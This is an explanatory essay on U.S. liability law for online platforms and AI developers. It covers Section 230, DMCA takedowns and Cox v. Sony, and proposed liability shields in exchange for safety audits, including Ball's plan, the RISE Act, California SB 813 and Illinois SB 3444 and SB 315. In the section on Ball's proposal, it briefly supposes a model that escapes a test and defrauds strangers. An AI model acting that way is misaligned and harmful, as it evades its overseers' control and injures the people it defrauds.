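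### Zeran v. AOL

On April 25, 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts that joked about the attack. It told buyers to call "Ken" at the Seattle home number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with it. Zeran also used that number for his business, so he couldn't easily change it. He complained to AOL, which promised to take the post down but wouldn't publish a retraction, and more posts followed. Within days he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He never found out who had posted the ads.

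Zeran sued AOL for acting too slowly. He accepted that AOL hadn't written the posts, but argued that it became responsible once he told it they were false, as a bookseller can be liable for knowingly selling a libelous book. In 1997 the federal appeals court in Richmond, Virginia, rejected this argument. The court reasoned that if every complaint created a risk of liability, a service with millions of posts would have to investigate each complaint quickly or delete the post, and deleting would be safer. Anyone who disliked a post could then get rid of it by complaining.

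Other courts adopted this reading, and relabeling a claim rarely helps the plaintiff. *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a Delaware case in which the plaintiff alleged negligence, defective design, breach of warranty and fraud, among other things. The judge found that every claim was based on material that one man had created, and that Section 230 barred them all.

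### Notice and takedown

Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, explains that Section 512 requires every provider to have a "reasonably implemented" policy of terminating repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". Hosts and search engines must also act quickly to remove infringing material once they know about it or receive a proper notice, but they don't have to search for it. The removal rules don't apply to companies that only supply an internet connection, because they have nothing to remove.

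A photographer who finds her picture on a video site can send the site a notice that identifies the picture and the copy and states that she believes in good faith that the use is unauthorized. The site removes the copy and tells the uploader, who can send a counter-notice. The site must then restore the copy within 10 to 14 business days unless the photographer sues. The site never has to decide who is right, which keeps the procedure cheap.

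If the same site hosted a post falsely calling her a thief, she couldn't force the site to remove it. That difference gives people a reason to present complaints about their reputation as copyright claims.

### Wrongful takedowns

Section 512 comes close to the rule that Zeran wanted, so its record is a fair test of the court's prediction that platforms would delete too much. In the largest study, published in 2016, Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield randomly sampled about 1,800 takedown requests from more than 108 million that a public archive had received over six months in 2013, mostly for Google's search results. Human coders compared each request with the work and the page it identified.

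In 4.2 percent of the requests, the page clearly didn't match the work named in the request. At that rate, the full set contained about 4.5 million such requests. Another 28.4 percent raised questions about their validity, for example because the use might have been fair. The 4.2 percent figure is more reliable, since coders can't settle a fair use dispute by looking at a page. The study did not measure how often Google complied.

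Smaller experiments tested compliance directly. In 2004 Sjoera Nas of the Dutch group Bits of Freedom posted an 1871 text by Multatuli with ten Dutch internet providers and complained about it from a free email account in the name of an invented society. Seven of the ten removed the text, although it had long been out of copyright. Researchers at Oxford tried something similar with a chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. A British provider took the chapter down almost at once, while an American one asked for the formal statements that Section 512 requires, including one under penalty of perjury.

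One American provider is weak evidence, but the paperwork probably filters out some bad complaints. The penalty for false notices is weak because a sender is liable only for knowing misrepresentation. Defamation complaints would be harder to judge than copyright complaints, because a host can often tell that a video contains a particular song but can't tell whether a restaurant owner really cheated a customer. The *Zeran* court was right that removal on notice leads to wrongful deletions, and a similar rule for defamation would probably cause more of them than the copyright rule does.

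### How Cox lost its safe harbor

Cox Communications sells internet access to about six million homes and businesses. In 2013 and 2014 an anti-piracy company working for the record labels sent it 163,148 notices about customers who were sharing music illegally. Judge Allison Rushing's opinion for the federal appeals court in Richmond, reprinted in Cox's *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2024), describes a thirteen-strike policy that began with no action and went on to email warnings and suspensions. Cox accepted only 600 notices a day from the labels' trade association, and it reset the count for customers it had cut off and then reconnected. Over the two years it terminated 32 customers for breaking its rules and more than 600,000 for not paying.

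In 2018, in an earlier case brought by the music company BMG, the same court held that Cox couldn't use the safe harbor because it hadn't reasonably implemented its policy. The labels, led by Sony, sued that year over 10,017 songs and recordings. Without the safe harbor, Cox had to defend itself under ordinary copyright law, though it wasn't automatically liable. In 2019 a jury found that Cox had infringed willfully and awarded $99,830.29 per work, or $1 billion in total.

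The appeals court threw out part of the verdict in 2024. It held that Cox wasn't liable as a supervisor who profited from infringement, since customers paid the same flat fee whether they infringed or not. But the court upheld the finding that Cox had contributed to the infringement by continuing to serve customers it knew would infringe again, and ordered a new trial on damages.

On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed unanimously. Justice Thomas wrote for seven justices that a provider contributes to infringement only if it induces infringement or sells a service tailored to it, and that knowing some customers infringe isn't enough. Sony objected that the safe harbor would then be pointless, and Thomas answered that Section 512 creates defenses, not liability. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had made the safe harbor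 obsolete. In a passage that PYMNTS quotes, she wrote that providers could now serve every infringer "without lifting a finger to prevent infringement".

### Whether the conditions still matter

The ruling reduced the liability that companies selling internet access face without the safe harbor. Suppose, using invented figures, that enforcing a real policy would have cost Cox 5,000 customers paying $70 a month, or $4.2 million a year. Before 2026 that would have been worth the money, since even the minimum award of $750 a work would have cost Cox $7.5 million in this one case. Now the safe harbor protects Cox from almost no liability, so Cox would have little reason to spend the $4.2 million.

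Mass Law Blog argues that the Court has removed the threat of liability behind all of Section 512, including takedowns. Ochoa disagrees, and his argument is stronger. A host that stores infringing files can still be liable for its own copying, or for profiting from infringement it could have stopped, and neither claim requires intent to infringe. The safe harbor covers both claims. Suzanne Hengl, a lawyer interviewed in Bloomberg Government's *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners*, also doubted that platforms could now ignore notices. A takedown costs a video site very little, whereas an access provider that cuts off a customer loses that customer's revenue.

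The head of the Copyright Office told senators in May that the ruling had left "a bit of a hole in the law" (Donaldson, 2026, *Can Congress Fill the Cox v. Sony-Sized Hole in Copyright Law?*). IPWatchdog's *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony* (2026) replies that the cooperative system for handling infringement survives. Members of both chambers have since introduced bills to let courts order providers to block foreign piracy sites, as Law360's *Bipartisan Legislation Floated To Fight Foreign-Website Piracy* reports. Blocking would at least avoid the worst feature of the old rule. As Sotomayor pointed out, an infringement notice identifies only an internet connection, which may serve a family, a hospital or a university dormitory, so disconnecting it also punishes people who did not infringe.

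### Making Section 230 depend on reasonable care

In 2017 the law professor Danielle Citron and the legal writer Benjamin Wittes proposed that a platform should keep its Section 230 immunity only if it took reasonable steps to prevent or address unlawful uses of its service. They were concerned about sites that host stalking, threats and nude pictures posted for revenge, whose owners could ignore victims or even encourage the abuse. The steps required would depend on the platform, so a small blog wouldn't need as many moderators as Facebook.

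Critics answered that this would destroy much of the immunity's value even for careful companies. A judge can often decide from the complaint alone that a user wrote the post, but whether a company took reasonable steps depends on its staffing, its records and what it knew, which the plaintiff can investigate before trial. Engine, a group that represents startups, has estimated that getting a suit dismissed at the outset costs $15,000 to $80,000, while defending one through this investigation can cost $500,000 or more. A small platform would probably delete the post rather than risk that cost.

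A recent ruling may weaken the protection in the same way without any new condition. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is only a defense to liability, not a right to avoid a lawsuit. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that the law's main benefit was early dismissal of bad cases. Judges can still dismiss cases early, but a platform that loses its first motion to dismiss will usually have to wait until the end of the case to appeal.

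The cost objection is strong against a general standard of reasonableness but much weaker against a short list of specified steps, such as answering complaints within a fixed time, because a judge could check those quickly. But companies may follow the list while defeating its purpose, as Cox did with its thirteen-strike policy.

### The 2018 sex-trafficking amendment

Congress has significantly narrowed Section 230 only once. Backpage, a classified advertising site, ran prostitution ads, including some placed by traffickers who were selling children. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred a suit by three women who said traffickers had sold them through the site when they were minors. A Senate investigation then found that Backpage had edited ads to hide signs that the person being sold was a child.

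Despite these facts, the large technology companies opposed the bill until its sponsors narrowed the kind of knowledge that would make a platform liable. It then passed the House by 388 votes to 25 and the Senate by 97 to 2, and became law in April 2018. The law created an exception to immunity for certain sex-trafficking claims and a new crime of running a site with intent to promote prostitution, but it didn't add a condition that platforms could satisfy to keep their immunity.

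The results were poor. Federal agents seized Backpage under older laws five days before the president signed the bill. Craigslist closed its entire personals section rather than risk liability for some of the ads. By March 2021, prosecutors had brought one case under the new criminal provision, according to the Government Accountability Office. Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf surveyed 98 sex workers online, and 72 percent reported that their finances had become less stable after the law passed. The respondents volunteered, so the percentage may not hold for sex workers in general.

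The original EARN IT Act of 2020 would have made part of platforms' legal immunity conditional. Platforms would have kept their immunity from claims over child sexual abuse material if they certified that they followed a national commission's best practices. Opponents feared that the commission would discourage encryption. A Senate committee replaced the condition with an exception that removed immunity for these claims, and the bill never reached a vote of the full Senate.

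Attaching conditions to Section 230 immunity is difficult partly because platforms already have it. Congress has nothing new to offer them and would have to take the immunity away from companies that built their businesses on it. Many users would also be worse off if platforms deleted more content. Congress found it easier to leave the immunity alone and pass a mandate. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces it. More drastic proposals are still circulating, including a 2026 Senate draft that would repeal Section 230.

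### Text that an AI model writes

Section 230 protects a company only from claims over information that someone else provided. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that many courts ask whether the company "materially contributed" to what made the content unlawful. In a case about the site Roommates.com, the site kept its immunity for an open text box where users described the roommate they wanted, but not for a search system that filtered listings by sex and sexual orientation.

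Two rulings by one federal judge on the same day in March 2026 show how a platform's use of AI can affect its immunity under Section 230. Both suits concerned fraudulent investment ads on Facebook and Instagram. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads, and Section 230 defeated the claim. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text and made images for the scammers, and the judge refused to apply the immunity. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the judge dismissed *Bouck* in June because a claim that Meta itself made false statements to sell shares belonged under federal securities law.

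The argument for protecting chatbots is that their output derives from users' prompts and other people's writing. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026) summarizes one scholar's similar reasoning that an AI platform can't be considered a speaker. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote Section 230, opposed extending it to chatbots, according to Brown Political Review's *Section 230 Is Not Fit for AI*. The argument for immunity is weak when a model invents an accusation that no person made. It is stronger when an AI search tool quotes a web page accurately, because the page's author supplied the words. Summaries fall somewhere in between, and no appeals court has settled whether immunity covers them.

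Developers don't seem to be counting on Section 230 immunity. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google after its models allegedly made false claims to users that several women had accused him of sexual assault and that he had a criminal record. Judge Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, let the suit proceed in July. Google's three arguments concerned damages, publication and its state of mind, not Section 230. In another case, Character.AI and Google cited the First Amendment when they tried to end a suit over a teenager's suicide, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025).

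A developer can win without Section 230 immunity. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a radio host's defamation suit, partly because ChatGPT warned users about errors and OpenAI had worked to reduce them, according to Quinn Emanuel. But the case took almost two years, whereas a platform with a good Section 230 defense might have ended it in months. Protection from such suits would therefore benefit developers, and because they don't clearly have it yet, Congress could attach duties to it from the start.

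## Liability protection for AI developers that accept safety checks

AI developers facing lawsuits today have to rely on uncertain defenses, such as the user warnings that helped OpenAI in Georgia. Lawmakers have proposed firmer protection for developers that publish safety information or let outsiders check their models. So far, these proposals have failed in the two states that debated them most closely. California removed the protection from its bill before passing it. Illinois left a bill with a liability shield in committee and passed another that requires audits without giving developers legal protection in return.

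### Private regulators

The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) sets out the fullest version of the offer in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. He proposes that a legislature create a commission to license several private regulators, each with its own safety and security standards. A developer could choose one of them, submit to a yearly audit and receive a certificate. While it held the certificate, nobody could bring a tort claim (a civil claim for a wrongful injury) against it for a customer's misuse of its model. A fraud victim could still sue a fraudster who had used the model.

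A developer that acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence couldn't use the protection. It also wouldn't cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, for instance if a model escaped from a test and began defrauding strangers. Claims under statutes, such as civil rights and consumer protection laws, wouldn't be affected. As a milder alternative, Ball suggests full protection only for incidents below some threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. A neutral party would then have to estimate the damage before any lawsuit.

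Ball took the idea of competing regulators largely from the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. He expects competition to hold down costs and let regulators specialize, perhaps in freely downloadable models. The danger is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator. Ball responds that the commission could revoke a negligent regulator's license, which would end protection for every developer it had certified, including those that had done nothing wrong.

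Developers would lose their liability protection if the commission revoked their private regulator's license, which gives them a reason to avoid a lax regulator. But revocation, the commission's main penalty, would then do so much damage that officials might never use it, much as the FCC rarely took away broadcast licenses. If two private regulators covered all the leading developers, revoking one license could end protection for half the industry over one company's mistake.

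### What a certificate does in court

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to help break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer for negligence. The hospital ordinarily has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure led to the break-in. Before trial, in a costly stage called discovery, it can demand the developer's internal emails and test results.

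Under Ball's safe harbor, the developer shows the judge its certificate and the case usually ends before discovery. The hospital can continue only if it can already point to facts that suggest recklessness or gross negligence, and most of those facts are in documents it hasn't seen. An affirmative defense works nearly the same way. The developer has to prove it qualifies, but a valid certificate is enough proof.

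A rebuttable presumption is much weaker. The court assumes that the developer took reasonable care until the hospital produces evidence that it didn't, such as an engineer's email warning that the model's guardrails kept failing. The hospital would have needed such evidence anyway, because it already had to prove carelessness. So the presumption helps the developer much only if it is hard to overcome, for example because the law requires unusually strong evidence. It may not help at all if courts come to treat AI models as products, since companies can be strictly liable for defective products, however careful they were.

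The mildest option is to let the jury hear about the certificate and decide how much weight to give it. Courts can generally do this without a new statute, because companies can already argue that they followed good industry standards.

### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced a narrower federal bill, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act). To qualify for its protection, developers would have to publish information but wouldn't need outside testing. The bill covers only errors that an AI product makes while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client. If a radiologist relies on an AI tool that misses a tumor, the patient could sue the radiologist but not the developer. A patient who shows the same scan to a chatbot at home would keep any claim against the developer.

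To qualify, a developer must publish two documents before release and keep them current. The model card describes the training data, the tests, the product's performance and its limits. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including the hidden prompt the product receives before a user types anything, any "constitution" used in training, and the guidance given to people who rate its answers. The developer must also clearly warn professionals about known failures and unsuitable uses. It can redact trade secrets only if they are unrelated to safety, and it must justify each redaction in writing.

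Developers get no immunity for recklessness or willful misconduct, and the bill doesn't affect state claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation. A developer also has to update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new way the product fails. Suppose it learns on March 1 that its model confuses two drugs with similar names. If it publishes nothing, a patient harmed on April 10 can sue, provided the missing update caused the harm. A patient harmed on March 20 probably can't, unless a court decides that the developer's silence until then was reckless.

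The duty fits the privilege well, because the bill leaves the professional responsible for catching the machine's mistakes, and a professional can't do that without knowing where the machine tends to fail. But enforcement is weak. No agency reads the documents, so nobody would examine them closely until a patient sued. The model card must be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers", so the standard falls if every developer publishes less. Even a doctor who has read an excellent model card may miss a subtle error, and the doctor or the doctor's insurer would then pay the developer's share of the damages.

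The bill proposed a starting date of December 1, 2025, but Congress hasn't enacted it. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current two-year term ends in January 2027.

### How California's bill lost its shield

California's SB 813 at first closely resembled Ball's plan. Its sponsor was Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, though he wrote his paper in his own name. Under the March 2025 version, the state attorney general would designate private organizations to certify AI models and applications. A certificate in force on the day of an injury would be an affirmative defense to claims for personal injury or property damage, unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional.

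That went well beyond Ball's proposal, which covered only misuse by customers and left reckless companies open to liability. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called the bill's protection "near total immunity" and pointed out that it also covered businesses that merely used a certified product. In its example, a company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car kills a pedestrian, the family can't recover from the company or the developer. The state could take away the certifier's designation, but that would not compensate the family.

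The staff also noted that Fathom expected only a handful of organizations, itself included, to have the expertise to become certifiers. Ball's argument depends on regulators competing, but three or four might not compete much. If they did, they might compete by lowering their standards, since developers would be their customers.

Few groups with a stake in the bill liked it. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" were too vague. TechNet, a technology trade group, preferred the established international standards bodies. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already take the certifiers' standards into account if they were good, and that injured people shouldn't lose their claims because of poor ones.

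At the hearing on April 29, 2025, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the affirmative defense with a rebuttable presumption of due care that protected only developers. Any admissible evidence that the court found to be contrary would overcome it. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes that presumption in the version of May 1. The presumption was gone by the version of January 5, 2026. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists a new state commission and a new name for the certifiers, independent verification organizations (IVOs), but no protection in court. TechNet now objected that the plan lacked clear incentives, and it had a point, because a developer would have paid for verification and received no legal protection in return.

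Giving up the shield won over some opponents, or at least quieted them. In July 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) did not list the Consumer Attorneys or a children's advocacy group among the opponents. The committee also restored a small legal effect to the bill by adding a clause about audits as evidence. Amendments of August 24 then deleted the commission and its power to set safety standards. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, welcomed these changes.

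Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. According to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, it takes effect on January 1. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to decide what an IVO must show about its expertise, methods and independence, and how the agency can suspend or remove one. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but it can't accept a fee that depends on the result. No company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit.

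If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard "identified" through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. In the hospital's lawsuit, the developer could tell the jury that it had paid for an audit, and the hospital could reply that the auditor missed the flaw or that the developer ignored the auditor's warning. Read literally, the clause makes an audit relevant whatever the auditor concluded, and it doesn't require an IVO to have done the audit. Judges will presumably let juries hear the results as well.

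The Business Software Alliance objects that the law doesn't explain who identifies a standard or how. It also fears that companies will feel obliged to buy "voluntary" audits to protect themselves in court, and it wanted the law to state that the lack of an audit can't by itself prove negligence. The complaint about the standards is fair, and the agency should settle it before the first trial. The pressure to buy audits seems harmless by comparison, because it is a very mild incentive and takes nothing away from people who are injured.

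Other states may still offer stronger protection. TechNet's letter opposing SB 813 cited an Ohio IVO bill, HB 628, which would reportedly give verified developers a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. A draft federal bill would also use IVOs, but to check compliance with duties it makes mandatory.

### Illinois and the largest disasters

State Senator Bill Cunningham proposed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026), which would shield AI developers from liability only for "critical harms", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm would have to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill would cover developers that have trained a model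 with more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million worth of computing.

A developer would qualify if it hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a report summarizing its test results. The protocol would have to describe how the developer tested for critical harms and limited them, and the developer would have to follow it before releasing the model. The developer could redact proprietary information from both documents. It could skip them for a new model if it didn't reasonably foresee a material difference in capability or risk from one it had already evaluated.

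A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by signing an agreement that gave a federal agency access to its models for testing. The federal agreement would have been the most valuable condition in the bill, because someone other than the developer would have examined the model. But developers had no incentive to choose it, and publishing their own documents was easier.

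Under the Illinois bill's threshold, if a model helped someone make a nerve agent that seriously injured 99 people, all of them could sue the developer for negligence, but if the agent injured 100, none of them could. Ball's milder alternative does the reverse, giving developers strong protection against claims from smaller incidents and less or none above $500 million. That at least spares developers many lawsuits over everyday misuse, whereas the Illinois bill would have removed the threat of liability where carelessness harms the public most.

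*OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) reported in April that OpenAI supported the bill. According to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), the company argued that the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" and instead supported SB 3261, which would have required safety and child protection plans and made developers liable when their models seriously harmed children.

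Two law professors who spoke to Munis were also critical. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that liability for highly dangerous activities doesn't usually depend on whether a company meant to cause harm, and that intent involving AI would be very hard to prove. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because it demanded so little for so much protection. Weil is right that the bill demanded little. Most leading developers already publish safety frameworks, and California and New York require them, so the bill would have protected developers in exchange for documents that they were mostly producing anyway.

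The bill stalled, and the last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) is from May 22, when the Senate sent it back to the committee that assigns bills. By then OpenAI and Anthropic were moving toward agreement. Both publicly supported SB 315, which passed the legislature later that month, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6 (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*).

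SB 315 is a mandate that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes as largely mirroring California's SB 53, with one big addition, an annual outside audit. Large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire the auditor and give it all the materials it reasonably needs. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can see the full report, and the developer must publish a summary.

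The audits have a narrower purpose than Ball's certificates. They check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, so a company that carefully follows a mediocre framework can pass. Still, the requirement applies to every large developer and takes no claims away from victims. Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* reports that individuals can't sue under the new law. But the Act doesn't shield developers from ordinary negligence claims, and the hospital could try to use a published audit summary against the developer.

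SB 315 also leaves Illinois with little reason to later offer a liability shield in exchange for audits, since the largest developers now have to pay for them anyway.

### When the company can't pay

Trout defended a cap on liability by citing the limit that bankruptcy already sets. That limit also determines what a developer gains from a liability shield and what victims lose.

Suppose a model could cause a catastrophe costing $100 billion, and the chance of this is 1 percent a year. Precautions costing $50 million a year would halve that chance. A state offers complete immunity to any developer that takes them, and an outside body checks. (All these numbers are invented.) Let A be the most the developer could pay, including its insurance. Then:

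expected yearly liability = chance of catastrophe × the smaller of A and $100 billion

A developer that could pay $8 billion has an expected liability of 1 percent of that, or $80 million a year. The precautions would reduce it by $40 million but cost $50 million, so the developer doesn't take them. If the state offers the shield, the developer can spend $50 million to avoid $80 million in expected liability, so it accepts, and the chance of catastrophe halves. Victims lose an $8 billion claim, but it would have covered only 8 percent of the damage, and they are much better off with the lower risk.

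The trade looks very different for other companies.

| Most the developer could pay | Without the offer | With the offer | Victims' expected uncompensated loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | No precautions | Declines | Stays at $980 million |
| $8 billion | No precautions | Accepts, takes precautions | Falls from $920 million to $500 million |
| $20 billion | Takes precautions | Accepts | Rises from $400 million to $500 million |
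| $500 billion | Takes precautions | Accepts | Rises from zero to $500 million |

The smallest company has so little to lose that the shield isn't worth $50 million to it. The two largest would have taken the precautions anyway to reduce their own liability, so the state gives up the victims' claims and gets no extra safety. In this example the offer changes behavior only at companies that could pay between $5 billion and $10 billion.

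Real companies also misjudge risks, and a shield probably wouldn't help with that, because a developer that underestimates the danger also undervalues protection from lawsuits over it. If the largest company believed that the chance of catastrophe was 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent, it would put its expected liability at $10 million a year and see no reason to spend $50 million on precautions, even in exchange for the shield.

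A law that simply required the precautions would be better for victims in every row, because all four companies would take them and victims would keep their claims. The case for a shield must therefore depend on the costs of lawsuits themselves or the difficulty of passing and enforcing a good mandate.

### Whether lawsuits are worth giving up

Ball makes a serious case against the lawsuits. Only about half of the money that American tort defendants pay reaches victims, and the rest goes to lawyers and other costs. Juries with no special knowledge of AI would set the first safety standards, in whatever order cases came to court. Plaintiffs would also tend to sue the richest company involved, even if another was more to blame. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese startup that ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business deployed Manus and caused harm, he argues, Anthropic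 would be the easiest company to sue, whatever its share of the blame.

He also compares AI developers with telephone and electricity companies, which aren't liable for their customers' crimes, and thinks a technology with even wider uses should have the same protection. To show where liability might lead, he imagines a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence, and asks whether the water's seller should be liable for everything people then do with their minds.

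The comparison is weaker than it looks because a model, unlike a telephone company, may write the fraudulent emails itself. Ball's own list of useful safeguards includes monitoring for illicit requests and making models harder to trick, so a company could fail to take reasonable steps of this kind. Negligence law wouldn't make the owner of the spring pay for every crime, because a victim would have to show that the owner had neglected a reasonable precaution and that the neglect led to the harm.

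Freely downloadable models are a harder case. A developer that releases a model's weights can't monitor how people use the model or stop them from removing its safeguards. Ball argues that a court comparing this developer with one that keeps its weights private would always find something more the first developer could have done, and that any liability would therefore become strict liability in practice. Courts might be more careful, but the worry is reasonable, and a protection limited to developers that release their weights would be easier to defend than one for the whole industry. The state would then have to decide what could count as a safety check for a model that anyone can alter.

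Another argument for a bargain is that where a mandate can't pass, an offer that some developers accept may be better than nothing. California's legislators repeatedly tried to require independent audits of AI systems, but none of those requirements had become law by July 2026, and SB 53 lost an audit requirement before it passed. The argument became much weaker when Illinois enacted compulsory audits with the support of OpenAI and Anthropic.

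The California Senate's staff made the strong counterargument that a developer that can still be sued has a reason to keep looking for new dangers, while a certified one has little reason to do more than the certifier asks. Under the original SB 813, a business that used a certified product would even have been better off not looking for dangers, because it could lose the defense only for intentional harm. Frequent audits would reduce this problem but not remove it, since developers change their models more often than once a year.

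Some advocates want to make suing easier instead. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, testified for Illinois's H.B. 5044, which takes its liability rules from a model bill that the group wrote. H.B. 5044 would treat chatbots as products and make providers strictly liable for the harm their chatbots cause. That approach suits cases in which a chatbot encourages its user to commit suicide better than it suits the hospital's case, in which a criminal did much of the damage and the developer may have taken every sensible precaution.

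The largest gap in Ball's plan is that it provides no compensation for victims. He points out that a federal program for people injured by vaccines, which replaced most lawsuits against manufacturers, delivers an estimated 85 percent of its money to those people, compared with half in the courts. But that program pays victims, while under his proposal the hospital would get nothing from the developer and could only sue the criminal, who may be unknown or penniless. Under a shield closer to the vaccine program, each protected developer would pay a yearly fee into a fund, which would compensate victims who showed that a covered model had caused their losses, without making them prove carelessness. The RISE Act, SB 813 and SB 3444 included no such fund.

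## Overriding state AI laws in return for federal duties

Congress could cancel Illinois's compulsory audits because they rest on a state law. Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all, which lawyers call preemption. Some federal laws set a ceiling that states may not exceed, while others set a floor and let states add stricter rules. Several AI developers have asked Congress for a ceiling. In 2026 lawmakers began to attach conditions to it, including published safety plans, outside audits and a federal power to halt a dangerous model.

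Unlike the liability shields proposed in California and Illinois, this bargain would not let individual companies opt out, because Congress would impose the duties and override the state laws in the same statute. The acceptance formula therefore predicts only whether developers will lobby for or against the bill.

### What California and New York already require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a report on each new model before releasing it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic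 risks from models they use internally. The law protects safety staff who report such risks, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to bring it close to California's law, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The act uses the same revenue threshold as California's law but allows only 72 hours to report an incident, creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, and sets a higher maximum fine of $3 million for repeat violations.

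The two laws overlap so much that a developer complying with one has done most of the work for the other. Developers worry more about laws that states haven't passed yet. They sell the same model in every state, so the strictest large state would in practice set the rule for the country.

Suppose a developer spends an extra $5 million a year filing similar reports in several states. It also sees a 10 percent chance each year that a large state will pass a much stricter law, which would delay its next model by a month and cost it $600 million. (These numbers are invented.) A federal ceiling is then worth $5 million plus 10 percent of $600 million, or $65 million a year. If the federal duties cost it $40 million a year, the developer gains $25 million a year and should support the bill.

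### The attempt to give relief for free

Congress first considered overriding state AI laws without asking developers for anything in return. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that removed the ban.

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an order against state AI laws. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. It also asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

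The order helps developers much less than a statute would, because a president can't cancel a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge that a law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law, and California can keep enforcing SB 53 in the meantime. The next president could also revoke the order, as Trump revoked Biden's order on data centers.

### A three-year freeze in return for audits

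Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the first detailed offer on June 4, 2026, when they released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits twice a year of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the freeze covered how companies develop models, not how people use them.

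The draft would still have displaced a wide category of state laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could displace the three state laws on frontier developers, in California, New York and Illinois. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Trahan's office acknowledged it would also have displaced AB 2013, California's law on training data summaries. Losing AB 2013 was a poor trade, because an audit of whether a model could help build a weapon does not help an illustrator find out whether a developer copied her drawings.

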